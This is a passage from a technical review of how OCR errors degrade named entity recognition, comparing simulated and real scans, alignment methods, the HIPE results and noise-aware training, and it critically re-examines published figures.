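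For English models of this generation, each point of WER lowers F1 by roughly 0.4 to 1 point. Dutch losses are mostly in the same range, but some Spanish losses are 1.4 to 1.9 points.

### "From 90% to 50%"

Hamdi and colleagues summarise their English results as a drop from 90% to 50% as the WER rises from 8% to 50%, but none of their English systems fell that far. The three LSTMs fell from about 90% to about 60%, and CoreNLP, the weakest system, fell from 85.1% to 49.2%. The summary combines the LSTMs' starting score with CoreNLP's final score.

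The 2019 pilot reports a larger fall, from 90% to 60% at a WER of up to 20%, which Moore and Lauren (2026) still cite in *Syllable- and Word-Level Evaluation of Tibetan OCR*. But the table behind this figure seems to mix English and Spanish results. Its scores for the original text and for undamaged images match the 2020 English scores, while its scores for the four kinds of damage (84.1, 77.1, 68.8 and 64.7) match the 2020 Spanish scores from the same type of LSTM. The pilot's test set is supposed to be English Reuters news, yet it has the same number of name tokens as the Spanish test set, 6,178. In the 2020 English scores, the LSTMs lose 16 to 20 points at a WER of 20% to 22%, not 30.

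### Which damaged names survive

Hamdi, Linhares Pontes and colleagues (2022), in *In-depth analysis of the impact of OCR errors…*, examined each damaged name in the English pages, using the LSTM from the table. In 59% of the damaged names, the OCR text differs from the original by one insertion, deletion or substitution, and in another 23% it differs by two.

Names with more OCR errors are much harder to recognise. In the 2019 pilot, the system failed on 38% of names with one error, 69% of those with two and all of those with more. It recognised "Madrid" when Tesseract read it as "Madnid", but not when Tesseract read it as "Nudaid". In the 2022 analysis, some names with three to five errors were still recognised, but almost all of these had several words with the errors spread over them. No name with six errors was recognised.

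A missing character does less harm than an extra or wrong one. The system recognised 79.5% of the names whose only error was a deletion. Hamdi and colleagues don't explain why, but perhaps it is because a name with a missing letter still consists entirely of letters, whereas OCR often inserts punctuation marks or spaces.

In the pilot, 77% of the names that the system got wrong contained an insertion, 73% a substitution and 68% a deletion. These shares overlap because a name can contain more than one type of error. They also depend on how common each type is, so they don't show how much each one harms recognition.

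Two kinds of damage stand out in the 2022 analysis:

| Error | Damaged names | Still recognised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong first character | 822 | 250 | 30% |
| Split or joined words | 530 | 102 | 19% |

A wrong first character can be another capital ("Opain" for "Spain"), a lowercase letter ("spain") or a non-letter (";pain"). The counts don't separate these cases, so they can't show how much of the harm comes from losing the capital. They also include names with further errors elsewhere. Still, 30% is far below the 62% of all names with one error that the pilot's system recognised, which suggests that the position of the error matters.

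Miller and colleagues have evidence that a model can do without capitalization if it is trained without it. When they converted news broadcast transcripts to all capitals in both the training and test data, IdentiFinder lost only 2.3 points. A model trained on clean text, however, learns to rely on capitalization, and OCR removes some of it.

Another table in the 2022 analysis seems to contradict these low rates. Its "Correctly recognized" column, next to the percentage of names that OCR damaged, runs from 98.9% for undamaged images to 70.4% for all four kinds of damage combined. If these were shares of the damaged names, the system would have recognised 80% of the damaged names on blurred pages, but in the pilot it failed on about 81% of them. They can't be shares of all names either, because 98.9% is higher than the system's 90.75% recall on the original text. Hamdi and colleagues don't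 state what the percentages are shares of, so the column can't support a claim about robustness.

### Counting characters, words or names

The percentage of damaged names, in the column beside it, is clearer and more useful. The rows don't specify a level of damage, but the range of error rates that Hamdi and colleagues give for this analysis fits the light versions. Here it is next to the WER and the loss in F1:

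| Page images | WER | Names damaged | Loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 8.5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Show-through | 8.5 | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| Phantom ink | 8.8 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| Ink spots | 21.8 | 23.0 | 16.8 |
| Blur | 20.0 | 28.8 | 19.9 |
| All four | 22.8 | 31.2 | 20.1 |

The share of damaged names explains much of the steep part of the curve. From sharp images to light blur, the WER slightly more than doubles, but the share of damaged names grows sevenfold. This share also ranks ink spots and blur in the right order, which the WER does not.

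CER is the worst predictor of F1 loss. Heavy ink spots have a lower CER than light blur (4.3% against 6.3%) but reduce F1 more. Across the ten English versions, the F1 loss per point of CER ranges from 0.7 to 5.1 points, a factor of seven, while the loss per point of WER varies by a factor of 2.4. This is because CER counts every wrong character, but once a word is unreadable, further errors in it make no difference.

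Missing the damaged names wouldn't explain the whole loss, though. If the system had missed every damaged name on blurred pages but otherwise done as well as on clean text, its recall would have been 71.2% of 90.75%, or 64.6%. With its clean precision of 91%, its F1 would have been 75.6, but it scored only 71.0. Some of the remaining loss probably comes from damaged names that the system marked with the wrong type or boundary, which F1 penalises twice. Errors in the surrounding words may account for the rest.

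Jaud, Hamdi and colleagues, in *Au-delà du CER et du WER* (2026), separated the effects of names and context. They first studied real OCR output to compile a list of 107 typical confusions, such as O and 0. Then they applied these to chosen words of the English CoNLL-2003 text, varying both the share of words and the number of wrong characters per word. They tested four strong systems from 2019 to 2021. These are the F1 scores when every word of the chosen kind has one error:

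| System | Clean | Names only | Other words only | All words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 92.9 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 45.4 |
| LUKE | 94.3 | 80.5 | 91.2 | 62.1 |
| ACE | 94.8 | 83.0 | 90.1 | 64.4 |
| CLNER | 94.0 | 79.0 | 85.9 | 59.0 |

Errors in names lower scores more than errors in all the other words together, as in MultiCoNER 2. When both the names and their context have errors, the drop is much larger than the two separate drops combined. ACE drops 12 points with damaged names, 5 with damaged context, and 30 with both. A model can apparently use the context to recognise a damaged name, and the name to make up for damaged context, but not when both are unreliable.

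F1 counts only names, so the high scores in the third column show that the models still find intact names in a garbled sentence. Jaud and colleagues instead say the scores are high because words outside names are easy to classify.

One proposal is to measure OCR quality by the share of name tokens that contain an error. This requires knowing where the names are, so a library can calculate it only for a labelled sample of its pages. The measure also ignores errors in the surrounding words, which matter when errors are widespread.

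Other work on newer OCR systems also suggests that general error rates are poor guides to how well names are preserved. Moore and Lauren tested nine OCR configurations on Tibetan and found no error rate that separated those that preserved names fairly well from the rest. Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues (2026), in *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription*, compared 18 configurations on typewritten pages from Uruguay's dictatorship. PP-OCRv5 had the third-lowest character error rate (CER) but ranked seventeenth by the number of names, dates and identification numbers it copied exactly. Chandra-OCR ranked twelfth by CER and second by exact copies.

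Moore and Lauren compare the names that a language model finds in the OCR text with the names it finds in the correct text, rather than with the usual human labels. This can make the loss look much bigger. When Gupte and colleagues did the same with CNN articles, F1 fell by 40 points, compared with 4 to 5 on the CoNLL data. They explain that every changed answer counts as an error, even when the answer on the clean text was already wrong.

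### Carrying the labels over

All experiments with real OCR software depend on copying labels from the clean text to text with different words in it. The usual method is to align the two texts character by character, with gaps where one of them has extra characters. Suppose OCR turns "heads for Baghdad" into "heads forBaghd ad". With @ for a gap, the alignment is:

| | |
|---|---|
| Clean | heads for Baghd@ad |
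| OCR | heads for@Baghd ad |

Although the characters match up perfectly, the tokens don't. The OCR text has the tokens "heads", "forBaghd" and "ad", and a program needs a rule for tagging the last two. If it tags any token that contains part of the name, the answer counted as correct is "forBaghd ad". A model that marks only "ad" then gets no credit, although no answer is really correct. Neither the 2020 study nor the 2022 analysis gives a rule for such cases, so the 19% recognition rate for split and joined names may reflect the labelling rule as well as the model.

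The standard algorithm for aligning OCR output with the clean text, Needleman–Wunsch, compares every character of one with every character of the other, so doubling the length of a document quadruples the work. RETAS finds words that occur only once in each text, uses them as anchors and aligns the stretches between them. Gupte and colleagues combined both methods and got a 15- to 20-fold speed-up on documents of about 4,000 characters. *Data Centric Domain Adaptation for Historical Text with OCR Errors* (2021) compares each OCR sentence with a window of the clean text and enlarges the window until the match is good enough.

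The alignment is least reliable where the OCR is worst, because few words are left to match. If it is off by one word, the label goes to the word next to the name, and a model that marks the name correctly is charged with a false detection and a miss. If a model finds all 100 names in a text but five labels are misplaced this way, its F1 is 95, and the five missing points look like an effect of noise.

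Some of the Spanish results raise this suspicion. Between light and heavy show-through, the WER rises only from 4.9% to 5.4%, or about 260 more errors in 51,500 words. Yet the best LSTM's F1 falls from 84.1 to 75.1, a large drop for so few extra errors unless nearly all of them are in names. Faulty alignment on some pages could cause such a drop, but the published scores aren't enough to check this.

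Earlier collections attached the name labels to the output of one OCR program, so switching to a better program meant labelling everything again. Lawrie, Mayfield and Etter (2020), in *Building OCR/NER Test Collections*, tied the labels to places on the page instead. They took 72 pages of the Chinese newspaper *Renmin Ribao*, recorded the box around each line of text, and had people label the names in the correct text. Each character is a token, because Chinese has no spaces between words. When a new OCR program reads the pages, the software uses the boxes to put the correct text in the same order as the OCR output, then aligns the two by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The labels, which took 1,444 hours to make, can then be reused.

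Page positions prevent large alignment errors, but the scoring still needs a rule for missing and extra characters. Lawrie and colleagues insert an empty token wherever one text has a character that the other lacks. An empty token in the middle of a name gets the name's label, and any other empty token counts as outside a name. If OCR drops the second character of a three-character name, a model that marks the other two still gets full credit. If OCR drops the first character, a model that marks the other two has done equally well but gets no credit, because the name it marks starts one token late.

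Lawrie and colleagues also found that sentences broken up by page layout lowered the model's score three times as much as wrong characters did. Their OCR program had a character error rate of 2.3% on the test pages. When the model received whole sentences, it scored 68.5 on the correct text and 67.5 on the OCR text. When it received the OCR text one box at a time, as it comes off the page, it scored 64.5.

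Mariño and colleagues found a similar problem with the CER inside names, dates and numbers, which also depends on an alignment. The OCR system Dots-OCR had a CER of 97% on identification numbers, yet 53% of those numbers appeared somewhere in its output without error. The researchers attribute such results to tables and lists, which the software may read in a different order.

Jaud and colleagues avoided misplaced labels by changing characters inside the original tokens, so that each token kept its label. Models lost much less on this text than on simulated scans. With one error in each of 40% of the words, Flair lost 10 points and ACE lost 5. In the 2020 scans, light ink spots damaged 22% of the words, also with about one error each, and the LSTM lost 17 points. The difference may come partly from the newer models, from split and joined words, which Jaud and colleagues' method leaves out,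 or from misplaced labels in the scans. Separating these causes would require running one model on both kinds of test set. Real scans don't always produce large losses either. On digitised Finnish newspapers with a WER of 17%, an LSTM of the same family lost only 2.4 points.

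## Real OCR: digitised newspapers and archives

Hamdi and colleagues compared their simulated scans with the Finnish newspapers and concluded that the simulations predict what happens on real scans. The OCR text, from the National Library of Finland, has a character error rate of 6.96% and a word error rate of 16.67%. Hamdi and colleagues call these rates comparable to those on the simulated English pages with heavy show-through. They also point out that CoreNLP lost about as much on the Finnish text (9 to 10 points) as on those pages (9.8).

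Heavy show-through has a word error rate of only 8.6%, so the simulated English versions closest to the Finnish rates are light blur and the mix of all four kinds of damage. CoreNLP loses about 22 points on both. The LSTM that Hamdi and colleagues ran on the Finnish text loses 19 points on both, compared with only 2.4 on the real Finnish pages. Under this closer match, the simulation overstates the loss by a factor of two for CoreNLP and eight for the LSTM.

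Hamdi and colleagues suggest that the LSTM did well because the Finnish training set is larger and has only two types of name, persons and places. The way they counted the names is probably another reason.

### Names that OCR destroys

Ruokolainen and Kettunen (2020, *Name the Name*) built the Finnish corpus from newspapers and journals printed between 1836 and 1918. They labelled persons, places and organisations on 271 pages of hand-corrected text. They trained two taggers on 237 of these pages and tested them on the other 34, once on the corrected text and once on Tesseract's output for the same pages.

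This design isolates the effect of OCR because the two versions of the test pages differ only in transcription. They have the same subjects, old spellings and forgotten people, and the training text comes from the same collection.

One of their taggers was Stanford's, which is also the one in CoreNLP. The other was an LSTM of the same design as the one Hamdi and colleagues used. Here are the results of both studies:

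| Tagger | Text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (Ruokolainen and Kettunen) | Corrected | 87.0 | 77.6 | 82.0 |
| | OCR | 82.5 | 64.9 | 72.6 |
| LSTM (Ruokolainen and Kettunen) | Corrected | 87.2 | 77.3 | 82.0 |
| | OCR | 83.1 | 64.5 | 72.6 |
| LSTM (Hamdi and colleagues) | Corrected | 90.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| | OCR | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.4 |

Precision falls by about 4 points in all three cases. Recall falls by 13 points in Ruokolainen and Kettunen's tests but by only 1 in Hamdi and colleagues' test, and this difference accounts for nearly all of the disagreement between their results.

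Tesseract garbles some names so badly that no tagger could find them. Ruokolainen and Kettunen remove the label from any token with more than half its characters wrong, but still count the name as missed. Hamdi and colleagues report that recall hardly changes, which would be expected if they dropped such names from the count, but they don't explain how they counted. Hamdi and colleagues' scores on corrected text are also higher, only partly because they leave out organisations, so the two studies must differ in other ways.

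An error count in *Name the Name* shows the same effect. Stanford's tagger correctly identified about 370 fewer persons and places in the OCR text than in the corrected text. But the error count lists 456 missed names for the OCR text and 465 for the corrected text, so it seems to leave out the names that OCR destroyed. False detections rose from 220 on the corrected text to 374 on the OCR text.

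A library should expect to lose about 9 points, because someone searching its archive can't find a name that OCR has destroyed, even if the tagger isn't at fault. A developer choosing between taggers may care more about the smaller loss.

The 9-point loss also agrees better with older measurements. Miller's line, in which F1 falls 0.6 points for each point of WER, predicts a 10-point loss at a WER of 16.7%. Linear interpolation between the results for heavy phantom ink and light blur on the English simulated scans gives a loss of about 15 points. These comparisons are rough because they cross languages and because the WER is for the whole corpus, not the 34 test pages.

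At lower error rates the loss can be too small to notice. Ruokolainen and Kettunen cite a 2012 test by Rodriquez and colleagues on documents related to the Holocaust, in which OCR had read 88% to 92% of the words correctly. Correcting the text by hand did not significantly improve the results of any of the four taggers tested.

### Index cards read by a newer OCR model

Tesseract 3 is old software, but *Named Entity Recognition for digitised archival documents in German* (Garay, Vafaie and Sack, November 2024) reports a similar comparison using TextTitan, a transformer-based OCR model. The test material was 135 cards from a central index of people who had applied to West Germany for compensation for Nazi persecution. The cards are printed forms that clerks filled in by typewriter or by hand.

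Garay and colleagues ran two taggers on TextTitan's raw output and on a corrected version, with the names in each labelled by one annotator. Flair's German model was trained on general text, and EHRI-NER on documents about the Holocaust. Flair's F1 fell from 79 on the corrected version to 76 on the raw output, and EHRI-NER's fell from 81 to 76.

These losses of 3 and 5 points again leave out destroyed names. The annotator tagged a damaged name only if it had at most two wrong characters or had stray characters attached. The corrected version contains 2,033 names and the raw version 1,841. To estimate the loss with all the names included, we can use 2,033 as the number of names in the F1 formula. Flair marked 1,468 names in the raw text and got about 1,252 right, so its F1 becomes 2 × 1,252 / (1,468 + 2,033), or 71.5. EHRI-NER's becomes 71.6. The losses are then about 8 and 9 points, close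 to the Finnish result. This estimate assumes that every name in the raw version has a counterpart in the corrected one, which isn't certain because the annotator labelled the two versions separately.

Some of the names disappeared because the text on a card doesn't run line by line. The OCR output sometimes has the words in the wrong order, which separates the parts of a name. The raw version has 24% fewer organisations than the corrected one, 310 against 406. Garay and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Packer and colleagues, which found that wrong word order harmed the recognition of person names more than wrong characters did.

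Even with perfect transcription, both taggers fell about 20 points short of a perfect score, so OCR was not their main problem on these cards. Both did worst on organisations, which are mostly compensation offices that no longer exist. On the corrected text, Flair scored 45 on organisations, and EHRI-NER, which was trained on text from the same period, scored 58.

### Newspapers with a single transcription

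Most labelled historical text exists in only one version, which makes the effect of OCR errors hard to separate from other difficulties. The best-known collection of this kind comes from HIPE, a competition on finding names in historical documents. *Extended Overview of CLEF HIPE 2020* (Ehrmann, Romanello et al., 2020) reports on the first round, in which 13 teams worked on Swiss, Luxembourgish and American newspapers from 1798 to 2018.

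A team from La Rochelle called L3i had the best results, with a model built on BERT. Here they are, with the share of names in the test set that contain an OCR error. (The shares differ slightly between the 2020 and 2022 reports on the competition.)

| Language | Training tokens | Damaged names | Best F1 | Best F1, overlapping boundaries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 166,218 | 11–13% | 84.0 | 92.1 |
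| German | 86,961 | 13–15% | 79.7 | 87.8 |
| English | none | 6–7% | 63.2 | 80.6 |

English has the lowest score, 21 points behind French, even though it has the fewest OCR-damaged names, half as many as French. OCR errors alone therefore don't explain the ranking. The organisers released no English training articles, so L3i trained on the CoNLL-2003 news stories or on the French and German articles instead. Much of the English gap comes from boundary errors, since the score rises by 17 points when a partial overlap counts as correct.

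The difference between training text and test text therefore matters more here than the damage. Other things that come with old newspapers are harder to separate:

- Spelling changes. Ruokolainen and Kettunen found "Kiöpenhawni" for Köpenhamina, the Finnish name of Copenhagen, and "Kalefornia" for Kalifornia, and list such variants among the likely causes of errors.
- Many of the people are now obscure. In the HIPE articles, 43% of the mentions of persons refer to someone without an entry in Wikidata.
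- The text follows the printed lines, with words hyphenated at the ends. One HIPE team, SinNer, gained 3.5 points on French by splitting the text into sentences before tagging.
- People disagree about what counts as a name, for instance whether a long title belongs to it. Agreement between HIPE annotators was about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Ehrmann and colleagues compared the five best systems on French and German articles in periods of 20 years and found no strong link between date and score, even though the oldest articles have the oldest spelling and often the worst print. But they had removed any article too garbled for a person to read, and for English they could not find enough readable articles from 1850 to 1879. This selection probably hides some of the effect of age, and it makes HIPE scores too optimistic for a whole archive.

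### Damage inside the name

HIPE's annotators saw the page image as they worked and typed in what each name should have been. The organisers then calculated the equivalent of a CER for each name, so "Lonkom" for "London" has a damage of 2/6, or 0.33. However, HIPE can't show how results on a given article would change with better OCR.

Systems did much worse on damaged names than on intact ones, and damage of only 0.1 could halve a system's score. Damage up to 0.3 had about the same effect as damage below 0.1, but scores fell further above 0.3. Systems differed most on names with medium damage. The organisers plot these scores but don't list the exact F1 for each level.

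The way damage is measured may explain why the lightest damage does, surprisingly, as much harm as medium damage. A name with one wrong character has a damage below 0.1 only if it is more than ten characters long, so the lightly damaged names are all long. Many probably consist of several words or include a title, which makes their boundaries hard to get right even in clean text. Intact and damaged names also come from different places on different pages, and the words next to a damaged name are more likely to be damaged too. The wrong characters in the name therefore don't account for all of the halving.

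Suppose L3i's French system scored half as well on the 11% to 13% of names that are damaged by OCR as on the rest. Repairing every damaged name would then raise its F1 from 84 to about 89 or 90, closing only about a third of the 16-point gap to a perfect score.

The second round of the competition has a case where damage seems to matter even less. Ehrmann, Romanello and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Overview of HIPE-2022*, added more newspapers and a set of nineteenth-century scholarly commentaries on classical literature. In the commentaries, OCR damaged far more names in French than in the other languages:

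| Commentaries | Damaged names in the test set | Best F1 | Baseline F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 27.5% | 84.2 | 74.1 |
| English | 10.3% | 85.4 | 73.6 |
| German | 11.0% | 93.4 | 81.8 |

French scores are only a point below English, and the organisers take this as a sign that transformer models cope well with OCR errors in this material. The best French system scored 84.2 overall. If OCR damage halved its score on affected names, as it could in the newspapers, the system would have needed almost 98 on intact names, which is hard to believe for nineteenth-century print.

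The commentaries are unusual, however. About 40% of the French "names" are references to passages in books, which have a regular form and may be easy to recognise even with a wrong character. About 30% of the mentions in the test sets also appear in the training or development data, compared with 17% in the HIPE newspapers. And the share of damaged names doesn't measure how badly OCR damaged them.

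The team histeria pre-trained its model on digitised historical books and newspapers and beat the baseline, a multilingual model pre-trained on web pages, by 10 to 12 points in all three languages. The historical texts contain old spelling, old subjects and OCR errors, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain.

Scores on the newspapers from the first round did not improve after two more years of work. L3i scored 80.8 in French, 79.4 in German and 62.0 in English, slightly below its 2020 results. On the other newspaper collections, the best scores ranged from 47.7 for one German set to 78.7 for an English set whose only entities are places. Those collections have no record of which names OCR damaged, so any of the causes above could explain a low score.

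### Persons, places and organisations

*Assessing the Impact of OCR Quality on Downstream NLP Tasks* (van Strien, Beelen and colleagues, 2020) also compares two versions of the same articles, but uses a much larger collection of 30,509 articles with both raw OCR and human corrections. Many of the corrections came from readers of Trove, the Australian national library's newspaper site. The researchers sorted the articles into four bands by the similarity between the two versions, and drew 950 articles from each band to test the spaCy tagger.

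In the best band, with similarity above 0.9, spaCy scored 87 on persons and 76 on countries, cities and other political places. In the worst band, at 0.7 or below, it scored 63 and 54. Van Strien and colleagues conclude that OCR errors harm places more than persons.

Nobody labelled these articles by hand, so the tags spaCy gave to the corrected text count as the correct answers. This makes the loss look bigger, as it did in Gupte and colleagues' test on CNN articles. But the scores cover only the words that could be matched between the two versions, 78% of words in the best band and 30% in the worst. This leaves out badly garbled words, which makes the loss look smaller, especially in the worst band.

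Places lose more than persons in every comparison that van Strien and colleagues report, but the difference doesn't grow as the OCR gets worse. It is 11 points in the best quality band and 9 in the worst. Between those bands, persons lose 24 points and places lose 22, so whatever makes places more fragile for spaCy already affects fairly clean pages.

Studies with hand-made labels don't show the same order. These are the losses in F1 between corrected text and OCR text:

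| Material | Tagger | Persons | Places | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish newspapers | Stanford | 9.0 | 8.4 | 17.2 |
| Finnish newspapers | LSTM | 8.3 | 9.0 | 20.6 |
| German index cards | Flair | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| German index cards | EHRI-NER | 10 | 3 | 13 |

OCR errors reduce accuracy about equally for persons and places in Finnish, but far more for persons on the German cards. In the HIPE newspapers, light damage reduced accuracy more for places, and heavy damage reduced it more for persons. There doesn't seem to be a general rule about which type is affected more. The result probably depends on how long the names are, how often they recur and where they appear on the page.

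Three of the four taggers lose the most on organisation names. These names were also the hardest type on corrected text, and they made up only about 11% of the names in the Finnish corpus, so the taggers had few examples to learn from. Ruokolainen and Kettunen gave the Stanford tagger a list of more than 3,000 historical Finnish companies, but it did no better.

### What an error rate leaves out

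If a library knows anything about the OCR quality of a collection, it is usually the average error rate. Nguyen, Hamdi and colleagues (2026), in *Repenser l'évaluation de l'OCR pour l'extraction d'informations dans les documents commerciaux*, tested how well that rate predicts the loss when extracting particular items from a page. They used 6,680 labelled business documents, such as invoices, rather than historical texts. The task was to find fields like the invoice number, the supplier's name and the total.

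They added errors to clean text much as Jaud and colleagues did, using a list of 126 typical confusions, and made 300 noisy versions of each document. They put the errors in words that belong to the fields, in the remaining words, or in words chosen at random.

A field word can be defined strictly, as a word that matches text in a field and lies inside that field's box on the page, or loosely, as any word that matches text in a field. Under the loose definition, "Main" counts wherever it appears if one of the fields is "123 Main Street".

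The score is average precision, which rewards a system for finding the right fields and for ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones. These are results for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, which scored about 54 with the fewest errors:

| Words with errors | Share of words with errors | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Field words, strict definition | 2.5% | 41.6 |
| Other words | 18.7% | 41.6 |
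| Random words | 15% | 44.9 |
| Random words | 20% | 37.8 |
| Field words, loose definition | 18.3% | 21.0 |

Errors in 2.5% of the words, when they fell in the fields, did as much harm as errors in 18.7% of the words otherwise. In their text, Nguyen and colleagues put the equivalent at 16% for errors in other words and 13% for errors in random words, which is lower than their table implies. Scores on two documents with a word error rate of about 18% can differ by 20 points, depending on where the errors are.

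The 2.5% appears to be a share of all the words in the document. It comes from the highest setting, at which the program damages half of the chosen words. The fields make up only about 5% of the text, so damaging half of them raises the word error rate (WER) only slightly. The result therefore reflects how few words matter, rather than an unusual sensitivity to small amounts of noise.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested LayoutLMv3, which uses the position of words on the page as well as their text, and found it more robust than RoBERTa. Its columns for the two definitions of field words are almost identical, though the error rates differ by a factor of seven, so one column is probably a copying mistake.

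OCR errors can be concentrated in the important words on a form, even though nothing targets those words deliberately. The German index cards all have the same printed headings, and a clerk typed or handwrote the names. If OCR reads handwriting less well than print, most of the errors will be in the names, and the overall error rate will understate the damage to them. Nguyen and colleagues only substituted characters, so their test does not include the lost spaces and jumbled word order that cause names to be lost on real pages.

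## OCR errors and misspellings on the same test set, and two ways to reduce the loss

The losses described so far come from different texts and models, so we can't use them to tell whether OCR errors or misspellings do more harm. Namysl and colleagues measured both on the same sentences, the English test set of CoNLL-2003, first in 2020 and again in 2021. They also compared two remedies, training the model on corrupted text and correcting the text before giving it to the model.

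### Corrupting a word letter by letter

In 2020, Namysl and colleagues drew OCR errors from a character confusion matrix, not from page images. The matrix is a table with a row for each correct character and a column for each character that might replace it. Each cell holds the probability of that replacement, such as the chance that a capital I becomes the digit 1. They estimated these probabilities by comparing Tesseract's output on a large set of documents with the correct text and counting the confusions.

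The matrix also has a row and a column for ε, which stands for "nothing", so it can represent deleted letters (a letter becomes ε) and inserted letters (ε becomes a letter).

The program corrupts each word separately. Here is how it could turn "Ekeus" into "Ekcuis":

1. It puts an ε before the first letter and after every letter, which gives eleven symbols.
2. For each symbol, it draws a replacement at random from that symbol's row. Most draws return the same symbol.
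3. It removes every remaining ε and joins up the letters.

| Step 1 | ε | E | ε | k | ε | e | ε | u | ε | s | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | ε | E | ε | k | ε | c | ε | u | i | s | ε |

The spaces between words stay as they are, so each word keeps its label.

For training, Namysl and colleagues used a simpler matrix that is not based on OCR errors and has one setting, the noise level η. Each character has a probability of η/3 of being deleted and η/3 of being replaced by another, and each ε has a probability of η/3 of becoming a character. All replacements are equally likely, so an I becomes a Q as often as a 1. A five-letter word stays intact with probability (1 − η/3)^6 × (1 − 2η/3)^5, which is 58% at η = 10%.

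### The losses of 2020

The misspellings came from two published lists, one by Belinkov and Bisk and one by Piktus and colleagues. Namysl and colleagues replaced every word that had an entry in the list with one of the wrong spellings listed for it. Belinkov and Bisk collected theirs from Wikipedia's edit histories, where people correct each other's mistakes.

The tagger was an LSTM, and it received its word vectors from one of four sources. FLAIR and ELMo are language models that are themselves LSTMs, and GloVe is a fixed list of word vectors, which they combined here with vectors for characters. These are the F1 scores after training on clean text:

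| Source of the vectors | Clean | OCR errors | Belinkov and Bisk's list | Piktus and colleagues' list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR and GloVe | 92.05 | 76.44 | 75.09 | 87.57 |
| BERT | 90.91 | 68.23 | 65.65 | 85.07 |
| ELMo | 92.16 | 72.90 | 70.99 | 88.59 |
| GloVe and characters | 90.26 | 71.15 | 70.91 | 87.14 |

BERT, which reads subword tokens, lost the most on the OCR errors, at 22.7 points. Its score on clean text is below the 92.8 that Google reported because Namysl and colleagues only used BERT's vectors as input for the tagger and didn't train BERT itself on the task. The table therefore doesn't show how BERT would have done with that training.

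BERT lost 25.3 points on one of the two lists and 5.8 on the other, although both changed about half of the words (48% and 55%). The more harmful list did more damage per word, with a character error rate of 16.5% against 9.8%.

More oddly, BERT lost four times as many points on the OCR errors as on the milder list, even though the OCR errors had a CER of 8.9% and damaged only 35.6% of the words. Explaining this would require the number of damaged names in each version, which the 2020 study doesn't report but the 2021 study does.

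### The same error rate, half the loss

In *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021) produced OCR errors by turning each test sentence into an image, using a range of fonts, and running the OCR program Tesseract on it. Some versions of the test set had bent or skewed text, some had specks and other image noise, and one had both. They used Tesseract 4 for these and the older Tesseract 3 for an undamaged version. For the misspellings, they merged the two lists and replaced only some of the words, chosen at random.

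The tagger used FLAIR and GloVe vectors and was trained on clean text. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, show the loss divided by the percentage of tokens with errors, first among all tokens and then among tokens in names.

| Version of the test set | Wrong tokens | Wrong tokens in names | F1 | Loss | Loss per point, all tokens | Loss per point, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
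| Clean | 0 | 0 | 92.54 | | | |
| Tesseract 4, image noise | 3.53% | 3.61% | 91.50 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Tesseract 4, distorted text | 14.89% | 15.00% | 85.62 | 6.9 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Tesseract 4, both | 16.35% | 16.70% | 84.71 | 7.8 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Tesseract 3, no damage | 22.72% | 29.66% | 80.48 | 12.1 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Misspellings | 15.53% | 8.20% | 88.79 | 3.8 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The OCR-distorted text and the misspelled text have nearly the same error rate, 14.89% and 15.53%, but the OCR errors lowered the score by 6.9 points and the misspellings by only 3.8.

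OCR damaged 15.0% of the tokens in names and misspellings damaged 8.2%, a ratio of 1.83. The loss from OCR errors was 1.85 times the loss from misspellings, so the two kinds of error did almost equal harm per damaged name token.

Damage to the context can't explain the gap, because the misspelled text had more of it. The misspellings affected names less often than the average word, so they must have affected other words more than 15.5% of the time. OCR errors affected other words slightly less than 14.9% of the time. If damaged context lowers the score at all, as it did in Jaud and colleagues' test, an OCR error inside a name probably does a little more harm than a misspelling there.

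The lists leave names mostly unchanged because they collect words that many people misspell, and a surname like "Ekeus" is unlikely to be among them. A word without an entry stays correct. People who type names get them wrong too, and MultiCoNER 2 was built on the assumption that 80% of typing errors fall on names. If typists misspelled names as often as other words, the loss at this error rate would be about 15.53 × 0.46, or 7 points, the same as for OCR. This rough figure comes from one tagger on one set of news stories, but it suggests that the loss from misspellings was smaller because of the lists, not because typing errors do less damage.

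### Errors that come in clumps

Namysl and colleagues measured the share of wrong tokens in each sentence and found that the two kinds of noise also spread differently over the sentences. With real OCR output, many sentences had few errors or none, and a small number were hardly readable. With the confusion matrix, most sentences had a moderate number of errors, and few had none or very many. The matrix estimated from real OCR output gave the same bell-shaped curve as the simple one, because both corrupt each character independently of its neighbours.

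That is unrealistic. Sentences in the CoNLL test set have about 13 tokens. If each token independently had a 15% chance of being wrong, only 12% of sentences would be free of errors, and only about one in 800 would have more than half its tokens wrong.

Clumped errors damage a name and its context together, which Jaud and colleagues found lowers F1 much more than damaging them separately. But some clumped errors fall on words that are already unreadable, and the other sentences stay clean, so it isn't obvious whether clumped or scattered errors should lower F1 more.

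The two effects seem to roughly cancel out here. In 2020, the evenly spread OCR errors lowered the FLAIR tagger's F1 by 15.6 points at a word error rate (WER) of 35.6%, or 0.44 points for each point of WER. The real errors of 2021 lowered it by 0.46 to 0.53 points per point of WER, leaving out the version with very few errors. The error rates are too different for an exact comparison, but clumping clearly neither multiplied the loss nor eliminated it. The effect of clumping on training is easier to see, because a training set of only evenly damaged sentences contains few ruined ones.

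### Training on corrupted copies

Noise-aware training gives the model each training sentence twice, once clean and once corrupted. The program makes new corrupted copies on each pass through the data, so the same error rarely recurs. In 2020, Namysl and colleagues proposed two ways to use the copies.

Training adjusts a model to minimize a number called the loss, which is not the same as the drop in F1. Let L₀(x, y) be the usual loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct tags y of sentence x. Let x′ be the corrupted copy of x, and let α be a weight, which Namysl and colleagues set to 1.

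Data augmentation treats the copy as another training sentence with the same tags:

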